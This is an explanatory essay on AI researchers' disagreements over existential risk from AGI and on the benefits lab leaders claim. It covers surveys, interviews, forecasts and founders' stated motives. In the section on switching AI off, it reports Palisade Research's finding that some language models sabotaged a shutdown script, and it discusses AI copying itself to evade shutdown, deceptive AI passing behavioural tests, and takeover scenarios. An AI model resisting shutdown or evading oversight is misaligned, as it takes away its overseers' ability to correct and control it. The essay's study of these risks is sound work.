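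Field ran an experiment that could separate cause from effect. Each participant rated the statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and then rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, explained the alignment problem; Bill Joy warned about dangerous technologies in general; and Leopold Aschenbrenner described a dramatic near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

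Participants' concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase could have been due to chance. They found Russell's passage the most convincing, and some objected to forecasts that simply extended a line on a graph. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that a few minutes of reading won't make many sceptics worried.

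### What 97 researchers objected to in 2022

Longer conversations may do more. In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, Vael Gates of Stanford University interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers. Gates recruited 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Gates left dangers from advanced AI out of the invitation so that worried people wouldn't be especially likely to accept.

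During calls of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates put two arguments to the researchers and debated their replies. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 people who responded to the first argument accepted it, and 55 of the 91 who responded to the second accepted that one. These counts overstate agreement because they include anyone who accepted an argument at any point, even if they also rejected it. Fifty-eight people rejected the first argument at some point, so at least 18 did both.

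People who rejected the first argument often said that engineers would solve alignment as part of their normal work, or that testing would catch problems before release. Others said that perfect alignment isn't necessary, or that humans aren't aligned with one another either. In a talk on the early results, Gates (2022) replied that most people have little power over others and that humans share a biology, whereas AI systems might be powerful and alien. People who rejected the second argument most often said that nobody would design an AI's objective to produce such an incentive, or that humans or other AI systems would monitor the AI. Seventeen researchers said they worried more about people misusing AI.

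Researchers who expected AGI to arrive eventually were more likely to accept the arguments, but knowing the safety literature seems to have mattered less than Field's theory suggests. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and those who had accepted the first argument only slightly more often than those who had not. Thirty people who had never heard of alignment also accepted that argument.

When Gates contacted the researchers five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, though not necessarily toward more fear, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. The counts are rough, because one person did most of the sorting of answers and not everyone got the same questions. The interviews are out of date as evidence of current opinion, but people still raise most of the objections.

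### Is AGI near?

Researchers who think AGI is centuries away have little reason to fear it now. In Gates's interviews, 22% thought AGI would never happen, and some of the others put it more than 200 years away. In Field's later survey, 42% of participants still thought AGI was too distant to worry about.

Timing doesn't explain why Hinton and LeCun, the best-known opponents, disagree about the danger. In 2023, Hinton predicted smarter-than-human AI in 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence. LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible within 5 to 10 years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks.

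People who expect AGI to arrive at similar times can differ widely on how soon they expect AI to take charge. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 specialists who feared AI debate 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the worried and 90% among the sceptics. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would need physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many less common tasks would still require people.

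### Will present methods lead to AGI?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses. In it, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Similarly, only 27% of Field's participants agreed that existing methods can produce it.

LeCun is the best-known advocate of this view. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting text. LeCun says a system needs a "world model", an internal picture that lets it predict the results of its actions, learned from video, sound and other data as well as words. In a 2026 talk, he called the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build an alternative.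 He does accept that language models are useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

Hinton argues that predicting the next word really well requires understanding what the text is about, so training on text can achieve much more than it sounds like it could. Events since the AAAI survey support him more than LeCun. Systems built around language models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is part of what Field's definition of AGI requires. But companies have also added much to these models, including training by trial and error and tools that let them act, so someone who told the AAAI that scaling alone would not be enough could still claim to be right. LeCun's main complaint is that these systems don't understand the physical world, and success in mathematics and programming doesn't show that they do.

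If LeCun is right about language models, AGI may come later and in another form, but it would not necessarily be safer. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he lists what AI systems still need, including persistent memory and the ability to plan actions to fulfil an objective. Carlsmith's argument for existential risk is about systems of this kind.

### Will AI systems have goals of their own?

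LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans want to survive and gain status because evolution favoured ancestors who had those drives, but engineers build AI for other purposes and don't need to give it such instincts.

People who fear AGI can accept all of that, because the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a survival instinct. In Hinton's version, an AI that can set its own intermediate goals would notice that having more control helps with nearly everything else. So LeCun has to show either that AI won't pursue goals in this open-ended way or that its goals will include effective limits. He argues for the second, proposing systems that pursue objectives within built-in guardrails, which he says would make them safe by construction. He compares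 the task to making air travel safe through careful engineering and regulation.

Bengio agrees with LeCun that dangerous goals are avoidable, but doubts that companies will avoid them. In *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023), he warned that a superintelligent system pursuing goals even somewhat different from ours could become catastrophically dangerous. He has since proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals in it. He thinks AI could have remained a tool, but companies are building agents instead.

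LeCun's guardrails will work only if engineers can specify them without loopholes and training makes the system respect them. The tomato and key experiments that Thorstad collects show how specification and training can each go wrong, but they can't show that LeCun's design would fail, since nobody has yet built it at the scale he has in mind.

### Can people switch them off or correct them?

In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Gates heard the same idea in 2022 and replied that an AI as intelligent as a person might foresee the attempt and copy itself elsewhere first. Some researchers suggested not telling the AI that it could be shut down, but Gates thought a system capable of operating in the real world would figure out that it could be.

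In a 2024 BBC radio interview, Hinton said he knew of very few cases in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent, the main one being a baby and its mother. The comparison is weak evidence because the two relationships differ in important ways. Evolution shaped mothers to respond to their babies, and nothing comparable has shaped AI. But people design AI and can retrain it, while babies can do neither with their mothers.

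In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control AI without first giving it perfect goals. Organisations already limit what employees and software can do by restricting their access, monitoring them, checking their work and installing fail-safes. AI could work under similar restrictions, which would leave even a badly aligned system with little power to misuse.

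This answer depends on people keeping the restrictions in place when removing them would save money, and on AI not finding a way around them. Gates said in 2022 that no existing system resisted shutdown, but in 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research found that some language models sabotaged a script that would have switched them off before they finished a task, occasionally even after being told to allow the shutdown. The models may only have learned in training to finish tasks whatever the obstacle, but the theory of instrumental convergence doesn't require any other goal. The result supports the claim that AI can resist correction, but the researchers remained in control throughout, so it doesn't show that such resistance would succeed.

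### Will problems appear gradually enough to fix?

LeCun expects AI to improve step by step, so that engineers can find and correct its faults as they did with aircraft, partly by investigating crashes. On the Lex Fridman podcast, he said that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, and that AI breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He argued that if a malicious AI tries to manipulate you, your own AI assistant will be at least as smart and will block it like a spam filter.

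Koçak and colleagues compare his argument with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who appeared on the same podcast and thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Yampolskiy says keeping such a system safe would be like writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

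Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that engineers can practise on weak systems, but their methods must work the first time they are used on a system able to kill everyone. Those methods may fail at that point, because some problems appear only when a system is powerful enough to be dangerous. Many safety researchers accept much of this. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, alignment staff at Google DeepMind rated each of Yudkowsky's claims. The claims they agreed with most included the need to succeed on the first critical try and the claim that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. But they often agreed with a claim as stated and disagreed about how much danger it implied.

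*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues, in answer to Yudkowsky, that AI could do the alignment research. Developers would first need to align AI that is only about as capable as people, which should be easier than aligning a superintelligence. They could then run the equivalent of 10,000 excellent researchers at ten times human speed, which might solve in months the problems the field has not yet solved. The plan requires that AI stay at roughly human level long enough to do the work and that people can trust the results. Someone who expects AI to go from human level to superintelligence in weeks will find the plan much less reassuring than someone who expects that to take years.

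### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will change the world as fast as its capabilities improve. They use "normal" to mean something like electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. A new method has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work before it has much effect. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, such as in hospitals. Slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt. It also makes a takeover less likely, because people would trust an AI with important decisions only after it had proved reliable in less important ones.

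The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project reasoned in a similar way. They tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction improbable. The worried group instead compared AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. By that comparison, humanity is in danger as soon as AI becomes much more capable than people, even if institutions such as hospitals adopt it slowly.

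Neither comparison fits closely, because electricity didn't make plans and mammoths didn't build the humans who hunted them. A better test is how fast AI is spreading. It already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so at least one kind of skilled work has changed in a few years rather than decades. But these companies are unusually willing to adopt AI, and their work is the kind AI does best. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow adoption elsewhere doesn't settle the most important question for the existential argument, which is whether AI could gain power through these companies before the rest of society had adapted.

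Institutions could also fail slowly. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and AI interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), worries about AI systems that don't reliably follow social and legal rules. If banks and courts came to depend on such systems, people might lose trust in those institutions, much as depositors do in a bank run, and the economy might never fully recover. This could happen without superintelligence or a sudden leap in AI capabilities, so slow progress wouldn't prevent it.

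### How moderate differences multiply

Moderate disagreements about these questions compound, as they do across Carlsmith's six premises. In this invented example, two researchers assign a probability to each of the four core claims in the argument for existential risk, assuming the earlier claims are true.

| Claim | Worried researcher | Sceptical researcher |
|---|---|---|
| People build highly capable AI | 0.9 | 0.5 |
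| Some of it has the wrong goals | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| It seeks power to achieve them | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| People cannot correct it | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **All four** | **0.189 (about 19%)** | **0.003 (0.3%)** |

The worried researcher's final estimate is 63 times the sceptic's, although their answers to any one question differ by a factor of five at most. This also helps explain why arguments change so few minds. If the sceptic adopted the worried researcher's answer to the last question, raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, the sceptic's final estimate would still be only 1.5%.

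The Forecasting Research Institute's project ended with an even wider gap. Its participants debated for eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding wasn't the cause. The groups also looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

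The two sides disagree partly because sceptics distrust long chains of reasoning about the future. Each extra step makes the conclusion less probable, so the argument looks weaker as it becomes more detailed. But worried people can apply the same reasoning to survival. The Forecasting Research Institute's worried group described its view as being that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". If survival depended on four independent things, each with an 80% chance of going right, humanity would have a 41% chance of surviving.

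Researchers' views on whether AGI threatens humanity depend heavily on which outcome they treat as the default. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* argues that most machine-learning researchers have no confident theory of why AGI will be safe, but assume that things will go well unless they see overwhelming evidence to the contrary. Yudkowsky assumes the opposite. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his probability of catastrophe as above 95%, compared with 20% for Bengio and 10% to 20% for Hinton.

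Multiplying the numbers can also make them look more exact than they are. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one face has a star and two do not, but you can't see the other three. The chance of rolling a star is then between one in six and four in six, and a single figure would hide your ignorance of the other faces. The sceptic's 0.1 and the worried researcher's 0.5 could both be guesses within such a range. If so, the sixtyfold gap partly reflects how each of them guesses where they lack evidence.

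### Disagreement among safety researchers

Safety researchers don't all hold Yudkowsky's views either. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024, aiming for a range of opinions and backgrounds. All 17 at least partly accepted that AI is an existential risk. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews leave out the most pessimistic wing of the field. McLean counted only those who raised a point, so the people not counted did not necessarily disagree with it.

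Seven of the 17 interviewees expected takeover by a misaligned AI to some degree, while two explicitly argued against it. One of the two, Alex Turner, said that language models had turned out to understand what people want. Someone who asks a chatbot for a short program, for example, usually gets what they had in mind, unlike the people in old stories of misaligned AI, whose requests are often taken too literally. Turner thought an AI might still take over because a person had told it to. Another interviewee, Nora Belrose, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at about 5%.

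By contrast, an anonymous researcher on the alignment team of a major AI company gave a 25% chance of human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that people permanently lose power to AI, in AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*. Belrose and this researcher both work on AI safety, but their estimates are further apart than the medians of most groups in the surveys.

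McLean's interviewees also disagreed about how AI would develop. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, with some improvements, and four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan recalled that people once expected general intelligence to grow out of AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the world's best Go players, and thought the excitement about language models might be the same mistake. Belrose responded to such doubts by saying that deep learning "is not just a phase", because it has captured some of the brain's main insights. Four interviewees thought AI progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. David Krueger found it plausible that the world could go from roughly normal to out of control in less than a month, while Ajeya Cotra expected a transition of several months to a couple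 of years.

Nine of the 17 said the field had relied too much on abstract arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Many machine-learning researchers outside the field make the same complaint. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical work, saying there were no capable models to experiment on at the time, but he thought the best work was now all empirical.

The interviewees were also divided about remedies. Six were enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a neural network, but two were against it. Hubinger considered it essential, because a deceptive AI could pass any test of its outward behaviour. Cotra wanted more effort on such tests. She thought they might provide up to 85% of what the field needs, whereas interpretability had yet to show much progress. Three interviewees favoured slowing AI down in some form,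 but three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake. Belrose argued that during a pause researchers could test their ideas only on weak models, and that AI would advance more suddenly when the pause ended.

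## What good do AGI researchers say their work will do?

AGI researchers say their work could cure diseases, end poverty, speed up science, explain how minds work, protect humanity from other dangers and let people live much longer. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may still build AGI if these benefits seem large enough. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic say that people everywhere should benefit. They have also warned of serious dangers, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave these out of their one-sentence mission statements.

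### Curing disease and living longer

The most detailed account of the benefits is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biology researcher. Amodei finds the term "AGI" imprecise, so he writes about "powerful AI", meaning AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

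He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also could have come sooner. Scientists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, a gene-editing method, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. And since many discoveries don't depend on one another, AIs could pursue them all at once.

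Amodei concludes that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could deliver a century of progress in one year, because cells take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others. Clinical trials would take time too, but he thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. The mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 worked well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

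Amodei expects this progress to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most mental illness and perhaps cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more. He also thinks the human lifespan could double to about 150 years, though this prediction has the weakest support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years in the 20th century, and he suggests that another century's worth of progress could double it again. But he acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, which has little to do with slowing ageing. He also cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. This is better evidence, though many treatments that work in rats fail in people.

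All these predictions assume that people stay in control of AI. Amodei describes the world "if everything goes right", so his essay is about how much humanity could gain from AI, not how likely humanity is to survive building it.

### Ending poverty

Amodei is less confident that AI can end poverty, because economies depend on institutions and people's choices as well as technology. Annual output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI did little for poor countries, and guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

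Amodei describes a dream scenario of 20% annual economic growth in the developing world, half of it from better economic decisions and half from new technology. Several East Asian economies once sustained about 10%. He writes that 20% growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present output per person in 5 to 10 years, but it would take all ten. At that rate, output of $2,000 per person would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's was about $13,000 in 2024.

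Amodei also wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, so that authoritarian governments can't use it to dominate the world. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for supporting its strategy for promoting democracy. He hopes even its adversaries would eventually accept, but until they did, their people might have to wait for the cures.

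OpenAI's promise has no such condition. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that its main duty is to humanity and that it would use any influence over AGI "for the benefit of all", but it didn't describe the benefits. Sam Altman, its chief executive, is more specific in *Our principles* (2026). He wants to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible and expects them to use it to create wealth, make scientific discoveries and pursue their own goals. He says governments may need new economic models so that everyone can share in the wealth. Unlike Amodei, who mostly describes people receiving cures and rising incomes, Altman mostly describes people getting access to AI and deciding for themselves what to do with it.

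Altman's account of AGI's benefits suits OpenAI, which sells access to AI. He says OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power, despite its relatively small revenue, because it believes in a future of universal prosperity. The Decoder, a news site, reads his principles partly as a justification of OpenAI's business decisions and probably also as a reply to criticism of its deal with the Pentagon. But the spending isn't evidence of OpenAI's motives, because a company would buy the same computers whether it sincerely expected AI to make everyone prosperous or only wanted to make money.

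### Advancing science and understanding the mind

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, put the pursuit of knowledge first. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a 2026 conversation with James Manyika, he says that questions about reality and consciousness have obsessed him since childhood. He wants to know what time and gravity are, and thinks AI could help find out. He also told Fortune that he sees AI as "a way to understand our own minds".

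Hassabis's best evidence that AI can advance science is AlphaFold, which earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. An average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, far too many for a computer to try one by one. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 150,000 shapes that biologists had worked out over several decades, and the system learned to predict others in seconds. DeepMind then used it to predict the shapes of all 200 million known proteins and put the results in a free database. Hassabis hopes to simulate a whole cell next, so that biologists could do most of their experiments on a computer.

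AlphaFold shows that AI can speed up science and that a company can share the results with everyone. But AlphaFold isn't AGI, because it does little besides predict the shapes of molecules. It therefore also supports the view that society could have many of these benefits without building AGI.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, once worked on technology to assist people. In an interview with Justin Hendrix for *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2025), she argues that the pursuit of AGI pushes such work aside in favour of something nobody has clearly defined. She also thinks the vague promise of AGI helps people in power advance the technology they already want.

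Amodei thinks specialised tools won't be enough. Biologists often complain that AI can analyse their data but can't produce more of it, and he answers that powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments and invents new methods. If he is right, the largest benefits depend on the same ability to plan and act that worries people who fear AGI. Bengio proposes a Scientist AI without goals of its own, on the assumption that society could get much of the benefit without that danger. AI's recent proofs in mathematics give both men some support, because general-purpose systems rather than specialised tools produced them, without needing to run a laboratory or control anything outside a computer.

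Google DeepMind's official mission no longer includes its founder's intellectual goal. DeepMind once described its mission as "to solve intelligence, to advance science and benefit humanity", in a text that Lifeboat Foundation's *Welcome to DeepMind* reproduces. Google DeepMind now says its mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Its founder, Demis Hassabis, still calls himself a scientist first and foremost, so classifying the company by its current mission would miss much of what he says drives him.

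### Protecting humanity from other dangers

Some researchers hope AGI will make humanity safer overall. Amodei expects AI to help stop epidemics and make it much cheaper to deal with climate change. Altman wants to use AI to find weaknesses in important software before attackers do, and to develop defences that work against any pathogen. But he also expects AI to make it easier to create new pathogens, so some of this protection would only offset dangers that AI had increased.

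Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, considered a more drastic kind of protection in a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* The "nanny" would be an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance powers. It would stop people from destroying themselves with advanced technology, and would hold back much more capable AI until they knew how to build it well. In another 2012 paper, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Joel Pitt doubted that anyone could guarantee that AGI would be friendly to humans. They proposed ways to improve the odds, such as teaching it ethics in stages, much as people teach children.

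The case for building AGI as protection depends on whether it removes more danger than it adds. Suppose other threats had a 10% chance of destroying humanity this century and AGI would halve that chance. An AGI with a 5% risk of its own would leave humanity about as safe as before. If AGI carried a 25% risk, the median estimate among the safety leaders surveyed in 2026, it would make humanity less safe even if it removed every other threat.

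### Where they mention the danger

Amodei followed his essay on the benefits with one on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He lists five: AI that turns against people, terrorists who use it to kill, dictators or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment with extreme concentration of wealth, and unforeseen side effects of rapid change. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully. But he says the benefits add to the danger, because AI is "such a glittering prize" that societies find it hard to restrain.

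Hassabis also mentions benefits and dangers together. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), he asks how society can let well-meaning people use AI to cure diseases while keeping it from those who would misuse it. He separately asks how people can stay in charge of systems that act on their own and improve themselves, and calls this extremely difficult.

| Text | Main benefit | Who should receive it | Dangers mentioned |
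|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Not specified | All of humanity | Harmful uses, concentrated power, a race without time for safety |
| Google DeepMind's mission | Not specified | Humanity | None |
| Amodei on benefits (2024) | Health, longer life, less poverty | Everyone, though poor countries may lag | Mainly dictatorship and inequality |
| Amodei on dangers (2026) | As in 2024 | As in 2024 | Loss of control, terrorism, seizure of power, economic disruption, side effects |
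| Hassabis in TIME (2025) | Cures for diseases | Not specified | Misuse, loss of control |
| Altman (2026) | Prosperity, personal freedom | As many people as possible | Concentrated power, pathogens, cyberattacks, alignment problems |
| Goertzel on the AI nanny (2012) | Protection from dangerous technology | Humanity | Advanced technology, including AI |

OpenAI's official mission used to mention safety as well. Fortune (2026) reviewed the mission statements in OpenAI's filings and found that in 2016 the company wanted to help build "safe AI technology" and to benefit humanity without needing to make a financial return. Simon Willison's *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026) shows that by 2024 OpenAI had cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, told Fortune that it will be hard to hold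 OpenAI's boards accountable for safety without an explicit reference to it.

The change matters for accountability, but it's weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders stopped worrying. Altman discusses catastrophic harm in his principles, and in its 2026 statement *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says that automating everything "would be dangerous".

How much someone writes about danger is also a poor measure of how worried they are. Amodei says people mistake him for a pessimist because he talks so much about risks. He gives several reasons, including that a company praising its own product sounds like a propagandist. Another is that market forces make many of AI's benefits seem inevitable, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. But if those benefits are coming anyway, they can't be much of a reason for Anthropic to build AI. By his own reasoning, Anthropic can mostly help by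 making the route to them safer.

### What lab researchers told Jasmine Sun

Companies write their missions and principles partly for investors, governments and future employees. Jasmine Sun, a journalist in San Francisco, tried to find out what researchers at frontier labs say in private. She interviewed friends, acquaintances and strangers from the labs, off the record and for about an hour each, about AI's effects on the world and how hopeful they were. She described her method in a podcast episode recorded in June 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

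She asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets B grades. Nearly all said they had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years, and she says it's not uncommon for lab researchers to put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10%. She then asked why they were building AI and whether that felt contradictory.

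The most common answer was probably optimistic. These researchers accepted that AI would cause harm, but hoped for an end to disease, very cheap goods and perhaps immortality. Some looked forward to a life of leisure in which machines did the work and governments paid everyone an income. Sun thinks this vision sincerely inspires them. But it may appeal less to the people it is supposed to benefit. According to a summary by Qureshi, who hosted the interview, Sun says that a guaranteed income polls badly because most Americans want to work, and that many people don't want to live forever. She also often hears people ask where the promised cures are.

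Many researchers also believed that somebody would build AGI with or without them, so they might as well help make it safer. Some also said they wanted to secure their own future. If AI makes most human work worthless, people who own shares in an AI company may still be rich, while everyone else falls into what people in Silicon Valley call the "permanent underclass". Sun says most people use the phrase as an edgy joke. A smaller number of influential people in AI told her they didn't mind whether humans stayed in charge.

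Sun's interviews can't show how common these motives are. Some of the people she interviewed were her friends, and nobody else can check the answers because the conversations were off the record. Researchers could speak without fear of their employers, but they may still have wanted to look good to Sun or to themselves. She also asked for their reasons just after they had described the harm they expected, which may have pushed them to justify themselves.

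People's career choices are easier to check than their motives. A doctoral student at Berkeley told Sun that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to work at AI labs, and had chosen dissertation topics that would help them get hired. Those choices are consistent with wanting financial security, but also with wanting to work where the most advanced research happens.

### Stated motives and real ones

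A researcher can sincerely want to cure cancer and still work mainly for the money, the colleagues or the intellectual challenge. To find out which motive matters most, you would need to know what they would do without one of them. For example, if a safer, specialised tool turned out to be better at curing diseases, a researcher building AGI mainly to cure them should switch to that tool, while one who mainly wanted to understand intelligence would have no reason to.

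Nobody can run that experiment on a real career, but private letters, court documents and personal sacrifices are better evidence than a mission statement. People write more freely when they don't expect their words to be published, witnesses can go to prison for lying under oath, and few people give up something valuable for a cause they don't believe in.

Amodei says that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge suggests that money isn't their only motive, and it will be stronger evidence once they have kept it. But a person with $10 billion who gave away 80% would still have $2 billion, and the pledge doesn't require them to give up any influence or fame.

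DeepMind's early history is better evidence that its founders cared about more than money. According to Sun, who was reading a biography of Hassabis, the founders had no product and refused to commercialise their work, so investors turned them down and the company nearly ran out of money. They could have raised funds more easily with a more ordinary plan. They later sold DeepMind to Google for about $500 million, but they took the risk without knowing that would happen.

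The best-documented case is OpenAI. Elon Musk, who co-founded it in 2015, sued it in 2024, and both sides then released emails among the founders. In one from May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

The emails also show that OpenAI's openness was partly a recruitment tactic. In its 2016 mission statement, OpenAI said it wanted to "openly share" its plans. That January, Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote to the other founders that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He thought it would be fine to stop sharing the science as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now because it helped them recruit. Musk agreed.

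In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would control a planned for-profit company. Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that Musk's terms could make him the dictator. In the same email, he asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

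The founders talked about humanity's future even in private, which is some evidence that they meant what they said. But they were also bargaining with one another, and each side in the lawsuit released emails that helped its own case. After almost two years of working with Altman, Sutskever and Brockman still weren't sure what motivated him.

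## Does wanting to benefit humanity make researchers more careful?

Wanting to benefit humanity makes some AGI researchers more careful and others less so. In 2020, AGI projects that said they wanted to benefit humanity were somewhat more likely than others to take an interest in safety, but half of the projects with that goal either dismissed the danger or said nothing about it. People who want to help humanity may slow down for fear of harming it, trust that a system built with good intentions will turn out well, or hurry because they think more people will die the longer AGI is delayed.

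### Goals and safety in 72 AGI projects

The main source of data on goals and safety together is the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that has twice tried to list every AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) lists 45 projects, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) lists 72. Most of the increase came from better search methods, which revealed that at least 70 projects had already been active in 2017.

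The researchers read each project's website, papers and interviews and classified the goals it stated explicitly. A goal was "humanitarian" if it was to benefit humanity as a whole with AGI, for example by ending poverty or disease. It was "intellectualist" if it was to advance knowledge or to build AGI as an achievement in itself. A project could have several goals.

They also sorted projects by their attitude to safety. "Active" projects had dedicated efforts to make AGI safe, "moderate" ones acknowledged the problem without working on it, and "dismissive" ones argued that the concerns were mistaken. The table gives the main counts, with the 2017 projects sorted by the 2020 rules.

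| | 2017 inventory (45 projects) | 2020 inventory (72 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian goal | 19 | 38 |
| Intellectual goal | 23 | 26 |
| Profit goal | 1 | 3 |
| No goal found | 10 | 18 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 18 |
| Moderate on safety | 4 | 12 |
| Dismissive of safety concerns | 2 | 4 |
| No position on safety found | 26 | 38 |

Fitzgerald and colleagues expected projects with intellectual goals to pay less attention to danger, since they would see building AGI as worthwhile in itself. The 2020 data partly fit that expectation. One cluster consisted of companies that wanted to benefit humanity and engaged with safety, including DeepMind and OpenAI, which were working together on long-term safety research. Another consisted of academic projects that pursued knowledge and said little or nothing about safety. ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, simulates human thinking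 to understand it, and its website described only academic research.

The inventory also had a cluster of mostly small companies that did not engage with safety, and many of them had humanitarian goals too. Kimera, an Oregon company, wrote that AGI could cure cancer or eliminate global poverty, but Fitzgerald and colleagues found no position on safety.

The entries for individual projects in Fitzgerald and colleagues' inventory make a more direct comparison possible:

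| Position on safety | Humanitarian goal (38 projects) | No humanitarian goal (34 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 5 |
| Moderate | 6 | 6 |
| Dismissive | 3 | 1 |
| None found | 16 | 22 |

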